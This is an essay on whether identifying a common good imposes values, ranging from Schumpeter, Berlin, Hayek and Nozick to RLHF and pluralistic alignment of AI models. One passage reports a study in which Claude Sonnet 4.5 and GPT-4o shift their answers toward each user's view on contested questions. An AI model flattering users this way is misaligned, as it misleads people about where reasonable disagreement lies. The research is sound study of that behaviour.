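# Does identifying a common good always impose some people's values on others?

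## What counts as a common good, and what counts as imposing values

The common good of a group is what is good for its members taken together. Legislators appeal to it when they defend a tax or a new road, and philosophers from Plato and Aristotle to John Rawls have built accounts of politics around it. But people have long suspected that nobody can say what the common good is without putting some people's values above those of others. Galston (2007), in *An old debate renewed*, quotes Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, two American political scientists of the early 1960s, who thought that talk of "the public interest" often just expressed the speaker's own opinion about policy. If the suspicion is right, it applies equally to experts, legislators and the designers of AI systems that many people use.

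### The two-person argument

The reasoning behind the suspicion is short. Ann and Ben share a room with one heater. Ann wants 18 degrees and Ben wants 23. At 18 Ben loses, and at 23 Ann does. In general form:

1. Ann prefers x to y, and Ben prefers y to x.
2. Exactly one of x and y must hold for both of them.
3. So, whichever holds, one of them prefers an option that was available and did not get it.

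The argument is valid. Choosing an option overrides a person's preference if that person prefers another available option, and steps 1 and 2 guarantee that someone does. Compromise doesn't avoid this. If the heater can also run at 20.5 degrees and they settle on that, Ann would still prefer 18 and Ben 23, so the choice overrides two preferences instead of one, though each of them loses less. A choice overrides nobody's preference only if everyone ranks it at least as high as every other available option, which becomes harder to achieve with more people.

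But the conclusion depends on both premises, and neither always holds. People sometimes want the same thing, and many disagreements don't need one answer for everyone. If Ann and Ben want to listen to different music, for example, they can use headphones.

If Galston is right, the premises hold very often in public life. He thinks it is remotely possible at best that everyone in a society would consent to a single course of action, and he doubts that more than a few public actions, if any, leave some people better off and nobody worse off. This is a judgement about politics, not a theorem, but it is hard to name a tax that nobody would rather avoid, so a defender of the common good should probably not assume that conflict is rare.

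It is more promising to ask how the loser fares, because a person can miss out on her favourite option and still be better off than if nothing had been decided. A driver who would rather keep left, in a country that has settled on the right, is still far better off than she would be on roads with no rule at all. Nagel (1987), in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, treats coercion of this sort as unproblematic and traces the idea to Thomas Hobbes. On this view, I may want the state to force me to do something, provided it forces everybody else too, because we all gain from a practice that none of us could rely on otherwise.

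Something can serve the common good even if it leaves some people worse off. Galston cites the philosopher Virginia Held, who pointed out in 1970 that when the initial distribution is very unjust, it may be in the public interest for some people to lose. Abolishing slavery made slaveholders poorer, but few people would now see that as a reason to doubt that it was for the common good.

### Tastes, values and interests

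A preference is only a ranking of one option over another, and the two-person argument works whatever the reasons for the ranking. But the reasons matter a great deal when judging whether someone's values are being imposed. Suppose some friends are choosing a restaurant. One dislikes fish, another thinks nobody should eat meat, and a third wants satay but doesn't know she has a peanut allergy.

The dislike of fish is a taste, while the objection to meat is a value, meaning a standard for judging options, including those that affect only other people. The vegetarian, for example, minds what the rest of the table orders. The third friend has an interest in avoiding peanuts because avoiding them would be good for her, whatever she wants.

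The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, drew the line between tastes and values in a similar place. In his account, a person's tastes rank states of society by what that person consumes in each, while values add general standards such as fairness. He conceded that the line is not clean. Someone who enjoys a neighbour's well-kept lawn feels much the same pleasure as he takes in his own. Arrow also saw no formal difference between a man's dislike of factory smoke on his land and his extreme distaste for the existence of "heathenism" in Central Africa. Most of us would count the dislike of smoke and ignore the distaste for heathenism, but Arrow argued that this sorting is itself a value judgement. That supports the sceptic, because somebody has to decide which preferences count before anyone can combine them.

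People whose preferences conflict can still share an interest. Two villagers may quarrel for years over where to dig the well while both need clean water. The two-person argument concerns only preferences, so it leaves open whether Ann and Ben have a good in common.

### Three complaints in one word

Someone who says "you are imposing your values on me" may be making any of three complaints:

- The decision overrode my preference.
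- You decided for me by a standard that I reject. This is what imposing values means, strictly speaking.
- The decision was not legitimate: those whom it binds lack sufficient reason to accept it as binding. (People can have such reason and still think the decision wrong.)

Each can be true while the other two are false.

In the restaurant example, suppose the friends differ only in their tastes, and they vote three to one for Thai food over pizza. The vote overrides the fourth friend's preference, but the others haven't imposed a standard she rejects, because she agrees that the group should go where most of its members want to go. She therefore has no grounds to keep disputing the decision.

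Suppose a brother and sister ask their uncle to divide their late mother's books and promise to accept his decision. He gives the brother first pick because the brother is older. The sister thinks age shouldn't matter. The brother takes the atlases, which he wanted, and the sister gets the cookbooks, which she wanted. The uncle has overridden nobody's preference, and the promise gives both siblings reason to accept the result, but he has still decided for the sister by a standard she rejects.

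A decision can lack legitimacy even when everyone shares the values behind it. Suppose a club secretary forges the minutes of a meeting so that the club will pay for a new roof. Every member wanted the roof for the same reason, that the old one leaks, but the secretary had no authority to commit their money.

In the cases people fight about, the complaints tend to occur together. Nagel contrasts a man who prays for my soul with one who forces me to attend church or pay for its upkeep. The man who prays acts on a value I may reject, but he decides nothing for me, and Nagel thinks I can't really complain. The man who forces me overrides my preference, applies a standard I reject, and, on most liberal accounts, acts without legitimacy.

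Coercion can also appeal to values that the coerced person shares. If a man tries to drink lye during a psychotic episode, those who stop him override what he wants at that moment, but they appeal to the values of life and health, which he presumably shares when he is well. Nagel finds it much harder to say whether to force treatment on a Christian Scientist who refuses it on religious grounds. Nagel, who is not a Christian Scientist, asks whether he would want to be treated by force if he were. The medical reasons still seem good to him, but he also would not want others to override his religious beliefs, whatever they were. The patient's reason for refusing makes the case hard, more than the refusal itself.

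Nagel argues that a decision can be legitimate even if some people reject the standard behind it. He starts from the idea that we should not impose arrangements on others on grounds they could reasonably reject, but he says it would be impossibly restrictive to require every use of political power to rest on premises that nobody could reasonably reject. Reasonable people disagree about defence, health care and how much schooling the state should provide, and legislatures decide these things anyway. Nagel also separates justification from persuasion. A sound argument may fail to move an unreasonable audience, so legitimacy does not depend on convincing everyone.

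People often use "impose" more loosely, which makes the sceptic's claim too easy to establish. First Things' *The Accent of Choice* imagines three groups: one arranges society to favour marriage, another to favour cohabitation, and the third to favour free choice between the two. It says that all three impose their values on "the rest of us". The passage is right that choice is a value like the others, and that the third group's arrangement is therefore not value-free. But that group imposes its value only on those who reject free choice as the standard for such laws, and there may be many of them or few. Imposing a value on someone means deciding for them by a value they reject, not merely acting on a value. How often this happens depends partly on what people believe.

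The stricter definition still leaves a difficulty. The friend who lost the vote accepted majority rule, but suppose that she is the vegetarian and the other three had voted for a steakhouse. One can describe the standard as "go where most of us want", which she accepts, or as the majority's view that eating meat is fine, which she rejects, and both descriptions are accurate. Whether a procedure can remove the voters' values from a decision depends largely on which description one thinks matters.

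### What people mean by "common good"

"Common good", like "impose", has several meanings. Galston describes a survey by the philosophers Wayne Leys and Charner Perry, who asked seventy-five lawyers, philosophers and social scientists what the public interest was. Some said it was whatever a duly authorised government aims at. Others said it was the outcome of proper procedures, the greatest satisfaction of individual interests, or a standard of public order that cannot be derived by adding up individual interests. Three meanings matter most for the claim about imposing values.

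In political philosophy, "the common good" usually refers to shared facilities, such as roads, courts, clean air and civil liberties, and the interests they serve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good*, members of a community owe it to one another to maintain certain facilities, as a family owes it to its members to look after the house, because these facilities serve interests that every member has to a similar degree. This idea is wider than the economist's "public good", which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and nobody can be prevented from enjoying. Support for a university can belong to the common good even if some citizens never benefit from it personally.

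Philosophers who accept this picture still disagree about which interests belong on the list. Aristotle's central example was an interest in living the best life together, in activities such as philosophy and music, while Rawls's was an interest in equal basic liberties and a fair chance at attractive positions. They also disagree about what to do when groups' interests compete. On a communal view, citizens set these interests aside where they can, as a family whose house is on fire tries to save the house without asking whose bedroom to save first. On a distributive view, citizens take these interests into account and look for a fair way to divide the benefits.

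Thakkar (2022), in *Working for the Common Good*, raises the practical worry that very few goods benefit everyone. A national opera is worth nothing to some of the people who pay for it. Even the enforcement of contracts, which arguably helps everybody, helps the rich more than the poor. One can answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does about universities and the arts, that a facility may be a necessary part of a shared life without benefiting each individual. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on a view about what a shared life needs, and some citizens will not hold that view.

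The common good can also mean the greatest sum of individual welfare. On this account, one person's gain can make up for another's loss, so a policy can serve the common good even if some people lose by it. Galston recounts that economists came to reject comparisons of welfare between persons, and without such comparisons there is no total to maximise. Thakkar repeats an older moral objection, that the largest total might in principle require a small minority to become slaves of the rest. Nagel argues that if welfare means getting what one wants, counting everyone's wants equally is not neutral, because giving weight to every satisfied preference, whatever its content, assumes a particular view of the good that a person could reasonably reject.

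Finally, some people mean an ideal that holds independently of anyone's wants. Barry (1965) introduced the term "want-regarding" for principles that evaluate a policy by how far and how evenly it satisfies people's existing wants, and "ideal-regarding" for principles that use some other standard, such as the salvation of souls or the excellence of a culture. According to Arrow, a ranking of two states of society assumes a social good independent of desires if the ranking would stay fixed however much people's values changed. Such a good could be the common good even if everyone alive preferred something else. Arrow observes that philosophies of this kind have served to justify rule by secular or religious elites, though he adds that the connection isn't necessary.

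### One AI system, many users

A company that offers one AI model to many people has Ann and Ben's problem on a large scale, because its users disagree about what the model should say and refuse to do. Two common ways of shaping a model's behaviour expose this disagreement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. With an AI constitution, somebody writes a set of principles, and the developer trains the model to follow them. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that RLHF, as developers mostly practise it, aims at average preferences and smooths over legitimate differences between people. He also argues, though he does not measure it, that people's preferences overlap less as their number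 grows, until what they all share (justice, welfare) is too abstract to guide a model's behaviour. Unlike a heater, a model can answer two users differently, so the premise that one option must hold for everyone has less force. LaCroix mentions methods that keep different raters' judgements separate instead of averaging them, but he thinks commercial deployment tends to reward a single coherent set of answers.

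### Four views of the claim

People who respond to the claim that identifying a common good always imposes some people's values on others fall roughly into four camps. Some accept it and hold that every common good is really the good of some people, presented as the good of all. Others think that what is good for people is a matter of fact, as health is, and that experts can discover it without imposing anything. A third group, whose predecessors include Rousseau, looks for the common good in what people already share, or would share if they knew more and reflected longer. The rest give up on finding an answer everyone could endorse and rely instead on a procedure fair enough that even those who lose have reason to accept the result.

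## The view that every common good is some people's good

People who think that every common good is really the good of some can draw on Schumpeter's *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1943). Schumpeter attacks a theory of democracy that he traces to the eighteenth century. According to this theory, a common good exists and rational argument can make any normal person see it, so people miss it only through ignorance, stupidity or selfishness. The theory also holds that the people elect representatives to carry out their common will, much as a patient relies on a doctor to carry out his will to get well.

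Schumpeter replied that the common good means different things to different people. Some Americans want the country to arm heavily and fight for what it thinks right all over the world, while others think the country can serve humanity only by solving its own problems. He thought no argument could settle this disagreement, because ultimate values lie beyond the reach of logic, and that a compromise would only spoil both positions.

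Schumpeter thought that even if everyone agreed on the goal, they would still fight about what to do. Everybody may want health and yet disagree about vaccination. If every citizen became a utilitarian and wanted only the greatest total satisfaction, they would still have to decide how much satisfaction to give up now for the sake of the future, and whether capitalism or socialism produces more satisfaction.

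Schumpeter argued that without a common good there is no "will of the people" either, because the utilitarians had derived that will from individual wills converging on such a good. An election still produces a result, but there is little reason to call it what the people want. He added that politicians, economic interests and idealists manufacture much of the popular will, by methods he compared to advertising. He also remarked that the utilitarians had unintentionally reasoned from the interests of the bourgeoisie, which stood to gain from a cheap state.

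### Does disagreement show that there is no common good?

Schumpeter denied that there is a single common good that everyone could be brought to accept by argument. Even if he is right, there could be several acceptable common goods, or a single one that many people will never accept. Schumpeter himself gives a good example when he says that, until the end of the eighteenth century, doctors did next to nothing to keep people with measles or smallpox away from everyone else. Isolating the sick would have been good for almost everybody all that time, but hardly anyone acted as if they knew it.

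He would presumably answer that infection is a matter of fact, while the two Americans disagree about ultimate values. He may be right, but their dispute can't establish this, since it would look the same if one of them were simply wrong. Some of his examples also mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. A parent who refuses a vaccine because she thinks it causes some other illness has made a factual claim that doctors can check. If she refuses because she thinks the state has no business with her child's body, she is rejecting the standard by which the doctors want to decide.

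The sceptic doesn't need to claim that there is no common good, though. A decision imposes a value on anyone who rejects its standard, even if the standard is correct. If there is a fact about whether America should arm, a government that acts on it still imposes a value on the Americans who disagree. So disagreement is decent evidence that acting on an account of the common good will impose values on somebody, but weak evidence that there is no such good.

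Schumpeter's longest example also causes him some trouble. After the Revolution, France had both committed enemies of the Church and a growing number of angry Catholics. The peasants wanted their priests and processions back, but feared that powerful bishops would reopen the question of who owned the land. Napoleon, who ruled as a military dictator, settled the matter in 1801 and 1802 through a treaty with the pope and laws that allowed worship but kept the Church under the state. Schumpeter thinks no elected assembly could have done this, because neither side could give way voluntarily, though both could tolerate the result once somebody imposed it.

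He tells the story to show that government by the people may fail to give the people what they want. But if he is right about France, Napoleon identified something that was good for most of the French, even though it was probably nobody's first choice. That looks a lot like a common good without a common will. (Schumpeter's evidence is the shape of French society at the time and the popularity of the regime, and it is hard to know how popular a dictator really is.)

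### Values without a common measure

Schumpeter thought that compromise works best when the question is one of more or less, such as how much to spend on unemployment relief once everybody favours spending something. On whether to go to war, a halfway answer may displease everyone. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin had a more general explanation of why some conflicts resist compromise. In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he argued that liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all real goods, and that more of one often means less of another. A country that taxes inheritances heavily to give children a more equal start takes some liberty from their parents. That may be worth it, but Berlin insisted that the loss is still a loss, and that calling the result "true" liberty doesn't give any of it back. (He was just as suspicious of rulers who claim to speak for a person's "real self".)

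*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) puts Berlin's point in mathematical terms. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it either ranks one outcome above another or treats them as equal. If liberty and equality have no common measure, no such function can represent them both completely, and whoever writes one has to invent the weights for trading one off against the other. Spizzirri reads Berlin as saying that the right weights don't exist, rather than that we have yet to find them.

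It is tempting to conclude that one compromise is then as good as another, but this doesn't follow. Spizzirri's example is a system that moderates what people post online and must balance free expression and user safety, among other things. Take just these two, and suppose that we can at least score each policy on each value separately:

| Policy | Free expression | User safety |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 8 | 3 |
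| Middle | 6 | 6 |
| Strict | 2 | 9 |
| Clumsy | 5 | 5 |

The clumsy policy does worse than the middle one on both counts, so anyone who cares about these two values can reject it without weighing one against the other. The other three form a Pareto frontier, which means that no policy on the list beats any of them on both counts. Choosing among them requires weighting the two values. If free expression has a weight of *w* and safety a weight of 1 − *w*, the lenient policy scores 3 + 5*w*, the strict one scores 9 − 7*w*, and the middle one scores 6 whatever the weight. The lenient policy scores highest when *w* is above 0.6, the strict one when it is below about 0.43, and the middle one in between, so whoever picks the weight more or less picks the policy.

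Some engineers try to avoid this by keeping the objectives separate instead of adding them up. Spizzirri thinks this only postpones the problem. When the system eventually has to act, it must use an implicit weight, choose arbitrarily, or have a human decide every time.

We can probably do better than throwing out the clumsy policy. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out that we may be unable to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, yet we can easily say Mozart was more creative than a hopeless painter. So we can compare a composer with a painter without a common unit when the gap is large enough. Similarly, most people would accept a slight restriction on speech to prevent a massacre, and few would need to calculate anything. Berlin himself came to a similar view in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, a 1988 lecture, where he held that we can soften clashes between values by striking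 balances, and that the first public duty is to avoid extremes of suffering.

Many compromises are therefore still worse than others, even when the values involved are incommensurable. Incommensurability becomes a problem when several reasonable compromises remain and someone claims that one of them is best for everyone. A defender of the middle policy can't tell a free-speech enthusiast that she has miscalculated.

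Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, made a related argument against economic planning in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He argued that anyone who directs a whole economy towards "the general welfare" needs a complete scale of values that ranks every need of every person. The planner has to know whether children's milk matters more than farm workers' wages, and whether to pay nurses better or treat more patients. Hayek thought no society has such a scale, because people agree about a few of these questions and have never thought about most of them. If they agree to have a plan without agreeing on its purpose, they are like travellers who commit to a journey before choosing a destination, and most of them may end up somewhere they never wanted to go. Since an assembly can't agree on the details, it leaves them to experts, who have to supply the missing values themselves.

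Hayek's argument gets stronger as one body decides more things. It is strong against a planner who decides nearly everything, but much weaker against a town that wants a sewer, because the town only has to rank the sewer above whatever else it could buy with the money. Hayek accepted common action where people agree, and he was even willing to have the state guarantee everyone a minimum of food, shelter and clothing.

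That is awkward for companies that make general-purpose AI models, because people ask these models about almost everything. Spizzirri observes that a principle such as "be helpful and harmless" contains a conflict it doesn't resolve, so the model still has to put one ahead of the other in each case. A developer who wanted to settle all these cases in advance would need something close to Hayek's complete scale. The comparison is limited, since a chatbot doesn't usually allocate milk or wages and its users can ignore its answers.

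### One person's loss and another's gain

The American philosopher Robert Nozick objected to adding up gains and losses across people. Each of us sometimes accepts a loss for a greater gain, as when we go to the dentist now to avoid worse pain later, and the same person bears the loss and gets the gain. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that this reasoning doesn't extend to a society, because there are only separate people with separate lives, and no social entity that makes the sacrifice and then enjoys the benefit. When the state takes something from one person to help others, that person loses and the others gain, and he thought that talk of an overall social good covers this up.

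Suppose a village could save forty houses by building a flood bank across Carl's field. Carl lives on a hill, so the flood won't reach him, and he would lose a tenth of his crop to the bank. Nozick is right that the village is not a large person who trades some wheat for forty houses. But supporters of the bank can accept this and still think that the homes of forty families matter more than a tenth of one man's crop. They would be comparing the claims of forty-one households, without treating the village as a separate being.

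So Nozick needs another premise, that people have rights which others may not override just because the benefits are larger. He believed this, although he left open whether such rights hold even when respecting them would lead to catastrophe. John Rawls also complained that utilitarians fail to take the distinction between persons seriously, yet his theory can require a great deal of redistribution to the worst off. The separateness of persons is hard to deny, but people who accept it can still disagree about what Carl owes his neighbours.

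The argument is a serious objection to defining the common good as the greatest sum of welfare, but it matters less if the common good means facilities that serve an interest everybody has. If the flood would also reach Carl's house, he may well gain more from the bank than he loses in wheat. The villagers could also pay him for the crop, and then perhaps nobody loses. Nozick would say that in that case they should buy his agreement, which works unless Carl demands as much as forty houses are worth.

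### Letting people live under different arrangements

If no single good suits everyone, one remedy is to let people live in different ways. Nozick proposes this at the end of his book. He lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and doubts that one kind of life could be best for all of them. His utopia is a framework in which people may form whatever communities they like, so long as they don't force anyone else to join. A community may have strict rules, such as a ban on private property or alcohol, provided that its members joined freely and can leave.

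In the example of the shared room with one heater, Nozick's solution would be to give Ann and Ben a room each. If each can have the temperature they want, nobody has to work out which temperature is good for both.

AI researchers have developed a similar remedy called pluralistic alignment, which tries to preserve the disagreement between people's judgements. It responds to the averaging that LaCroix objected to in RLHF. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh trace the problem to the single scoring function that developers usually fit to everyone's judgements, and add that further training concentrates the model's behaviour around the resulting compromise.

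*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can do this. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

**Overton pluralism** means showing the range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A model of this kind would explain the case for expanding the car-free zone broadly, for expanding it with exemptions, and for leaving things as they are. Wu and Bodhwani measure success by two fractions. Coverage is the share of people's actual views that the model mentions, and validity is the share of the views it mentions that people actually hold. If residents hold four views, and the model lists three of them plus two that nobody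 holds, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. Validity is needed because a model could get perfect coverage by listing every possible opinion.

One way to build such a model is to combine a general model with several others, each trained for a particular community, and use another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system of this kind, Modular Pluralism, and proposes instead training a single small model to present several perspectives.

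**Steerable pluralism** means that the model adopts an outlook when someone asks it to. A user could tell it to put access for people with limited mobility first, and it would work out what that means for the streets. This is the closest to Nozick's communities, since different people can have different models by giving different instructions. But the model may change its answer in the wrong way, for example by producing a caricature when someone asks for the outlook of elderly residents. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want researchers to compare its answers with what members of the group say, and to include questions on which the group hardly differs from anyone else.

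**Distributional pluralism** means that the model gives each answer as often as people in some population do. If half the residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, then the model should give these answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. One can measure the error by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares:

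TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

A model's answers can be a small distance from a population's and still misrepresent some of the people in it, as two of Wu and Bodhwani's made-up examples show. In the first, people choose three answers in the shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The distance is only 0.1, but the model leaves out the answer that one person in ten chose. In the second, 80% of one group prefer option A, and 20% of another group of equal size do. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the whole population perfectly, because half of the population prefers A either way.

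Shapira and colleagues have a method of this kind that doesn't require anyone to sort people into groups beforehand. They learn a collection of scoring functions instead of a single one. If seven in ten raters prefer one answer to another, about seven in ten of the functions should score that answer higher. A developer can draw on these functions in proportion, or show users several good answers where the raters disagreed.

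There is some evidence that ordinary training pushes models the other way. Sorensen and colleagues compared people's survey answers in different countries with those of several language models, before and after alignment training. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two groups' answers are distributed identically. After alignment training, the distance between Google's Gemma model and Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The distance between Japan and the United States was 0.26, so the trained model was much further from either country than the two countries were from each other. The distance rose in nearly all the comparisons, with GPT-3 on a personality test as the exception. These models are now several generations old, and Sorensen and colleagues asked for larger experiments, so I wouldn't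 assume that current models behave the same way.

The three kinds of pluralism don't help equally with the sceptic's worry. A model that shows the range of views leaves the choice to the user, at least when the user is only asking for advice. A steerable model lets users choose the standard it applies to them. A distributional model is good for simulating a survey, but someone who asks it a question once gets an answer picked more or less at random, which is an odd way to treat an individual. This would be odder still in customer support, where Sorensen and colleagues think developers will want tightly controlled behaviour. A distributional model also repeats harmful opinions as often as the population holds them.

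Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that a system can be pluralistic across all its users and yet show each user only their own opinion. For example, a chatbot that agrees with everyone might tell motorists that car-free streets are a mistake and cyclists that they are long overdue. Its answers across the city may match residents' views very well, but no resident ever hears the other side. In the researchers' small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to shift towards the user's view on contested questions, and scored poorly on whether the shift had a principled reason.

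A chatbot that agrees with its user imposes nobody's values on them, so it seems to give the sceptics what they asked for. Vishwarupe and colleagues still see a problem with it, because they think pluralism requires that people can see where reasonable people disagree. That view is plausible, but it is also a value judgment, and some users would rather not have it applied to them. The researchers also admit that someone has to decide which reasons count as principled.

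### Separate systems for separate groups

One can also build different systems for different groups. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a party of diners who can't agree on a restaurant and split up rather than take a minority somewhere they really dislike. Each country could train a system on its own citizens' feedback, or a developer could collect everyone's feedback first and then group people who turn out to want similar things. A group that feels badly served by an existing system might also pool its money and build its own. These approaches avoid merging sharply conflicting rankings into one. Arrow proved that such merging has severe limits, and Mishra has since connected it to RLHF.

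Organisations have a particularly good case for systems of their own, because they are often entitled to set their own policies. Two companies may handle the same kind of decision differently without either being wrong. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) treats this as a form of steerable pluralism and warns against judging models by their final answers alone. In one domain it covers, models reached similar accuracy in their final answers even though they differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's way of deciding. A company that checks only the answers might therefore buy a model that applies somebody else's values and not notice until an unusual case comes up.

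But groups also disagree internally. A system for Catholics has to serve Catholics who differ about contraception, so its developer faces the original problem again with fewer people. The developer can divide the group further, but Wu and Bodhwani note that each division leaves fewer people to learn from, so the developer may end up inventing differences that the data don't support. If the divisions continue until everyone has a personal system, that may be attractive for writing emails, but it isn't much use for deciding whether streets should be car-free.

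How people are divided into groups can also change the result when a developer combines the groups' values. Suppose a developer gives equal weight to Christians and Muslims, so each group has half the influence. If the developer then counts Catholics and Protestants separately, Christians have two-thirds of the influence, although nobody has changed their mind. Weighting groups by size removes this problem, but then small groups have little influence, which may be what the developer was trying to avoid.

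### What separation can't settle

Some choices bind everyone. Schumpeter's two Americans can't each have their own foreign policy. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of the US federal government adopting a system that affects all its citizens. They say having two such systems would amount to splitting the country in two. They also worry that separate systems could divide people who would have got along perfectly well, as may happen to the party of diners.

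Groups also affect outsiders. If one community wants a model that helps its members write malware, the victims will mostly live elsewhere and will have had no say. Even systems built with good intentions may conflict when they act for groups with different aims, and Conitzer and colleagues think it might be best to avoid building AI systems with competing goals if we can. Preventing such harms requires rules that hold for all the groups, and the groups must either agree on these rules or have them imposed.

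Somebody also has to decide how much variation to allow, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. To show the range of reasonable answers, a developer must decide which answers are reasonable, perhaps by asking experts or by requiring a minimum level of public support. A 10% minimum would exclude a view that 8% of people hold, but with no minimum the model may give crank views the same standing as any other. To make a model steerable, the developer must decide which outlooks to rule out, such as those that call for hate speech. To make a model match a population, the developer must choose which population, and the right choice is far from obvious for a chatbot that people use all over the world. Sorensen and colleagues concede that pluralism may never be completely neutral, though they think it can still be fairer than giving one answer.

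Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, finds the same difficulty at an earlier stage, in the categories that people use to state their preferences. He describes a project in which members of 30 community organisations helped to train a model that generates pictures of public spaces. Workshops reduced 634 concepts of what makes a space good to six criteria, including safety, comfort and inclusivity. People then compared pairs of images, and a majority vote turned their judgements into training data. The resulting model did better than the original in tests, but many people had judged the two images equal, and Mushkani thinks this may sometimes have meant that the question had no good yes-or-no answer. He accepts that any computer system must simplify, but he objects to systems that let people supply opinions without letting them challenge the categories or the voting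 rule.

Giving them that power would help, but it would not remove every bound. Nozick's framework needs a central authority to stop communities from attacking one another and to protect people who want to leave. He admitted that it can't satisfy those he called imperialistic utopians, who want everyone to live in the same kind of community. They reject the standard that the framework applies to them, so it imposes a value on them, even if most of us are glad that it does. Nozick also found children a hard case, because they haven't chosen the community they grow up in, and he wanted to ensure that they learn about the alternatives. The family's freedom to move will do little to satisfy a father who believes that such knowledge will damn his son.

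## The view that experts can discover what is good for everyone

A sailor with scurvy needs vitamin C, whatever he believes about the disease. If the ship's doctor puts lemon juice in everyone's rations, he acts on a fact about the crew's bodies, and it would be odd to accuse him of imposing the values of people who like lemons. Those who think that experts can discover the common good want to treat politics in the same way. Their argument has three premises:

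1. There are facts about what is good for people.
2. Some people know these facts better than others do.
3. Someone who acts on a fact imposes nobody's values.

If all three are true, people who know what is good for everyone can act on their knowledge without imposing anyone's values.

### From Plato's navigator to natural law

In the *Republic*, Plato describes a ship whose owner is strong but slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of sailing. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to navigate, and they dismiss the one man who studies the stars and winds as a useless stargazer. Plato thought cities treat philosophers much the same way. He believed that only philosophers could come to know what is good, so he wanted them to rule, after training until they were fifty.

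According to *Clarifying the common good*, an essay on the use of the phrase in Catholic thought, Aristotle also thought politics should direct other kinds of practical knowledge towards the full human good, for everyone and not just one person. He called a constitution correct if the rulers govern for the common benefit, whether one person, a few or many rule. But he was less sure than Plato that the few know best. In the *Politics* he remarks that a guest judges a feast better than the cook, and the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder.

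Later philosophers in the natural law tradition held that anyone can discover what is good for human beings by reasoning. The best-known modern version is John Finnis's *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), which lists seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Finnis thought that people who reflect will see that knowledge, for example, is worth having for its own sake, and that someone who seriously argues against this undermines her own argument, since she presumably thinks her conclusion is worth knowing. He also held that the seven goods can't be measured on a common scale, so one person can reasonably devote her life to music and another to friendship. He saw the common good as the conditions that let members of a community pursue such goods for themselves, which leaves rulers much less to decide than Plato's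 philosophers had.

Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, argued in a 2020 essay and a later book that judges and other officials should read the American constitution in light of moral principles that promote the common good. He thinks just rulers may act for their subjects' good even against the subjects' own view of what is best for them, and that the subjects will come to thank them as the law improves their desires and habits. Like Thomas Aquinas, he accepts that moral principles leave many details for rulers to fix. For example, safety requires a low speed limit outside a school, but nobody can deduce from this whether it should be 20 or 25 miles per hour. The legal theorist Martin David Kelly has complained that it is unclear how Vermeule gets from such an abstract idea of the common good to the particular policies he favours.

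The promise that people will be grateful later is also weaker evidence than it looks. A woman whose parents made her practise the violin may be grateful at thirty, and her gratitude is some evidence that they were right because she knows plenty of people who never learned an instrument. But if a state shapes its citizens' desires for a generation and they then approve of it, their approval is little evidence that the state is good, because a bad state that shaped desires as thoroughly would get the same approval.

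One can accept natural law without giving the state this role. Under the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, larger communities should leave to smaller ones what the smaller ones can do well, and *Clarifying the common good* asks whether nations should promote virtue or leave it to families, schools and workplaces. It also concedes that the full Catholic idea of the common good depends on Christian beliefs about human beings and creation, and that people without these beliefs may not readily understand it. A government that acted on the full idea would therefore probably impose values on many of its citizens.

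### What the facts leave open

The first premise is hard to reject altogether. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) points out that accepting it requires believing very little. If gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust, and few people think that nothing is just or unjust. The second premise is about as hard to reject, since nearly everyone thinks that some other people have terrible judgement about politics.

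But knowing what is good for people doesn't always tell us what to do when we can't give everyone everything. Suppose a health service has money for one of two programmes. One would give 10 people 5 more years of life each, and the other would give 100 different people 0.4 years each, or about five months. Everybody accepts these figures. The first programme adds 50 years in total and the second adds 40, so a planner who wants the most years will choose the first, while a planner who wants to help the most people will choose the second. There are other things one could count, too:

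| What the planner counts | 10 people, 5 years each | 100 people, 0.4 years each |
|---|---|---|
| Years gained | 50 | 40 |
| People who gain anything | 10 | 100 |
| People who gain at least a year | 10 | 0 |
| Sum of the square roots of each person's gain | 22.4 | 63.2 |

The square roots represent the view of a planner who thinks the first few months matter most to each person and further time matters less. A much milder discount also favours the second programme. If a gain of *t* years counts as *t* to the power *a*, the two programmes tie when 10 × 5^*a* = 100 × 0.4^*a*, or when *a* is about 0.91. The second programme wins at any lower value. A planner who adds up years without discounting (*a* = 1) prefers the first programme, but she would prefer the second if she discounted longer gains only slightly.

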